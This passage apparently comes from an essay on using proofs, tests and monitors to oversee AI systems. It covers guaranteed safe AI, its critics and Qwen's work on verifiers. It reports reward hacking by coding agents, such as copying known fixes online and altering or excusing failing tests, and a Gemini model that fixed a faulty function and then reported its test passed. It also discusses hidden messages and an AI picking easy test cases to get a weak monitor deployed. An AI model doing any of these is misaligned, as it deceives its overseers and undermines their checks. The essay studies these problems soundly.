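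The post treats checking the formal statement as "dramatically cheaper" than checking the proof. This is usually true, and the approach works very well for Miranda's example, Fermat's Last Theorem. Checking only the statement saves an enormous amount of work for the Riemann hypothesis, but much less for quantum Yang–Mills theory, where experts had to judge the definition itself.

Miranda also suspects that most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed in mathematics. Even if that is true in principle, it helps a judge only when somebody has written the definition down and other people can tell whether it is right. Miranda is less convincing on limits, suggesting that Gödel's theorem and the halting problem might not apply if reality is continuous, and that nobody can find out. But these results are about programs and finite proofs, and every proof that a kernel checks is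 finite whether or not reality is continuous.

### World model, specification and verifier

A more ambitious plan would use proofs to control what AI systems do in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

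The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It only has to allow for everything that might. Write W for everything that can really happen, M for everything the model allows, and S for the outcomes that count as safe. Then

if W ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then W ⊆ S.

For example, suppose an AI system controls the heater in a tank of water that has to stay below 50 degrees. In the model, one minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 3 degrees, and the water never warms up when the heater is off. Once a minute, the controller switches the heater on if the water is below 46 degrees and off otherwise. If the water starts below 49 degrees, it stays below 49, because heating begins only below 46 and adds at most 3. The proof doesn't require knowing the exact temperature at any moment. But if the real heater can add 5 degrees a minute, the water can pass 50 even though the proof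 is still valid. A kernel can check M ⊆ S, but it can't check W ⊆ M, because that depends on how the physical heater behaves.

In most versions of the plan, the AI system has to submit a proof with each proposed action, and a gatekeeper lets the action through only if the proof checks. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter, describes a small version for software, a prototype that makes a language model prove certain conditions before its code may call any dangerous file-system function. In a case study, the model needed one attempt and 3,350 tokens to produce code that provably avoided a common weakness that lets attackers reach files outside a permitted folder.

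### Dickson on proofs about the world

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call this approach the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything. Andrew Dickson thinks such claims ignore what engineers already know about formal verification. Engineers used it on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only the code. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect code would leave the rest.

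Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. Predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann, who now directs a British government-funded program on the idea, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be crude and still safe if it errs on the side of caution. For example, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to rule out infection. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Checking the proteins is a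 much smaller problem than simulating a body, but somebody still has to model them correctly, and a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a poison.

Omohundro's reply, in the comments under Ammann's post, is stronger. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing else. This replaces a biological question with a comparison of texts, which a computer can do. The approach also follows Christiano's advice to reject whatever is not clearly good. The drawback is that every new sequence has to wait for the board's approval. Omohundro says the plan was never to have a computer work out which sequences are safe. But the 2023 paper describes AI systems that would refuse to make designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so Dickson's reading was natural.

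Dickson also asks how a customer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Nobody has a full answer, and in May 2026 Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* listed this among the program's open problems.

### Hatfield-Dodds and the unpickable lock

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than existing tools can analyze. Omohundro agrees that proving things about such a model directly is impractical, which is why the plan relies on a gatekeeper that checks proposed actions without needing any information about the model that produced them.

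Hatfield-Dodds's second argument is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that with this one they are at least written down where others can inspect them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds replies that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That isn't quite fair, since the guarantee holds only while W ⊆ M, which is the condition the monitor tests. But a monitor can detect a mismatch only after something unexpected has happened, which may be too late.

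He also doubts that verified tools can replace general AI systems. They would do worse at the tasks machine learning is best at, and a simple loop is enough to turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out. Ammann concedes part of this, saying that the approach suits areas scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates say the method is feasible in narrow areas but cite general dangers to show that it is needed.

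Ammann proposes a defense against one of those dangers, that an AI system might hide a message or a trick in its answer. If the system has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, which leaves no room to hide anything. This works for sorting a list, which has one correct result, but not for writing a sorting program, which can be done in endless ways. Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the system has in such cases.

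Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a coauthor of the guaranteed safe AI paper that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. He wins if there is no verified design with at least three physical copies by the end of December 2026, or if someone later picks the lock. Another commenter pointed out that much of the difficulty is in defining "pick". A definition that covers only known techniques could be easy to satisfy, but a new technique might still pick the lock.

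The program Ammann directs has since moved closer to the critics' position. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models had improved so fast that training specialized ones no longer seemed worthwhile. Ammann reports that £18 million went to tools for modeling and verification instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where proofs about code already work, though extending the work to energy grids and medical devices remains a goal.

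The change happened because AI has become extremely good at finding proofs. This partly answers another of Dickson's objections, that AI would not help much until it was dangerously capable. But Dickson expected AI to get good at finding proofs, and there is much less evidence of similar progress in building accurate models of bodies or societies.

### Proofs can be sloppy too

Proof engineers who want to use formal methods for AI security themselves warn against assuming that AI-written code must be good because it comes with a proof. The AI system may have proved something trivial. For example, a translation of Python code into Lean might come with a proof that assumes the code terminates, which could make the proof useless. The system may also prove something about the wrong program. When the engineers asked an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting function,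 it corrected the function first and then reported that the test had passed.

They add that designers did not build proof assistants to withstand hostile users. They proved that 1 + 1 = 3 in the prover ACL2, using a feature that lets a user take over responsibility for soundness. The public bug tracker for another proof assistant, Agda, listed 83 reports of proofs of False, nine of them still open.

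One reply was to write the program in Lean from the start, so that it needs no translation. Another was that Lean's weakness reflected a lack of effort, since its kernel had no known holes. The bugs in Lean's runtime and kernel weaken both replies, though Lean's verified checkers show how much effort can achieve. The engineers also warned that a proof may not establish what people think it does, and that problem has no comparable fix.

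### Tests, judges and users as stand-ins for intent

During reinforcement learning, an automatic verifier other than a proof checker scores most AI systems' attempts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, argues that for coding agents, producing a complicated solution is now easier than reliably checking it, the reverse of the old intuition. Every verifier is a proxy for what people want, and training pushes a model to exploit the difference between the two.

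The Qwen team judges verifiers on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Scalability is close to the cost reading, and robustness is close to the reliability reading. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the verifier captures, which is Pollack's second question in a new setting. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they capture little of the intent. AI judges also scale well and capture more of the intent, but they are easy to fool. Human experts are too slow for training.

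The team first trained a model to fix bugs in real software, with a test suite as the verifier. The model learned to cheat, for instance by finding the original programmers' fix online. The team then added a monitor that reads everything the model does and penalizes suspicious behavior, and kept updating it as new tricks appeared. These are the average results on three benchmarks:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
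|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without suspicious behavior | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with suspicious behavior | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The test results alone would suggest that the monitor made the model worse. The improvement in clean solutions is large, but the monitor used in training also determined which solutions counted as clean, so the top row would include any trick it missed.

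Other verifiers had different weaknesses. When AI judges scored web pages from their code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the finished page didn't reward this. For large programs written from scratch, the team had an AI agent pick the best of up to four versions and checked its choice against a full test suite. At first the agent chose correctly 57.9% of the time. Some agents repaired the program before grading it or excused failed tests. Better instructions raised the figure to 67.4%, but even more detailed ones lowered it to 59.6%.

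The team calls users the most faithful verifiers. It used an AI model to label more than 500,000 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive. A model trained on these reactions scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% after ordinary training on the same conversations. But users can react only to faults they notice, so a model could also learn to make its faults less visible.

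*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed verifier will work forever and that verifiers have to improve along with the models they judge. It cites Rice's theorem as support: no program can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs do. Like Wentworth's halting example, the theorem doesn't apply to programs that come with proofs. In an online discussion of the paper, someone who seems to be on the team added that each successful cheat reveals something people wanted but had not managed to put into words.

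A proof kernel comes closest to being an exception. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) attributes the success of this kind of training in mathematics and code to verifiers that are exact by construction. ARIA agrees with de Moura that proofs are much harder to cheat than tests. But the specification is still a proxy, so a model could still cheat by changing it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore freezes the specification before training and penalizes any attempt that alters it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth falls sharply once no mechanical check is available.

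### A research plan in two parts

Suppose an AI system proposes an experiment on a monitor meant to catch coding agents that tamper with their tests. The plan is to plant 500 cases of tampering, run the monitor on them, and deploy it if it misses none. A judge who can't design such experiments could split the plan into claims like these:

| Claim in the plan | What a proof could establish | What a person still has to judge |
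|---|---|---|
| 500 cases are enough to expose a monitor that misses 1% or more | The calculation | Whether the cases are independent, and whether 1% is an acceptable rate |
| The agent can't alter the monitor's records | That the code prevents it | Whether the hardware and surrounding software behave as assumed, as with seL4 |
| The analysis program counts misses correctly | That the code matches the definition of a miss | Whether the definition is right |
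| The planted cases resemble real tampering | Nothing | All of it |
| Nobody has done this experiment before | Nothing | Whether the search was thorough |
| This is the best use of the money | Nothing | All of it |

The first claim has a short formal statement, where p is the chance that the monitor misses a planted case:

∀p. 0.01 ≤ p ≤ 1 → 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99

The left-hand side of the last inequality is the chance of seeing at least one miss, which is about 99.3% when p is 0.01 and rises as p grows. A kernel could check a proof of this at once, and a person who knows basic probability can read the statement in a minute or two.

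But p describes only the planted cases, and the decision depends on how well the monitor catches real tampering. Suppose the monitor misses only 0.2% of the planted cases but 20% of real tampering, because the AI system that wrote the plan chose cases that are easy to spot. The chance that the monitor catches all 500 planted cases is then 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. So even though the theorem is true and the proof is valid, the laboratory has a good chance of deploying a monitor that misses one real case in five. A hostile producer would put its effort into choosing the cases, since a false calculation would fail the check.

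Christiano's helper, a second AI system, is useful for claims that can't be proved. If it finds an earlier paper on the same experiment, the judge can read the paper. If it finds a kind of tampering that the plan leaves out, the judge can run the monitor on an example and see whether it detects the tampering. If the helper finds nothing, the judge has some evidence that the cases are representative, but how much depends on how well the helper searches and whether it has any incentive to withhold what it finds.
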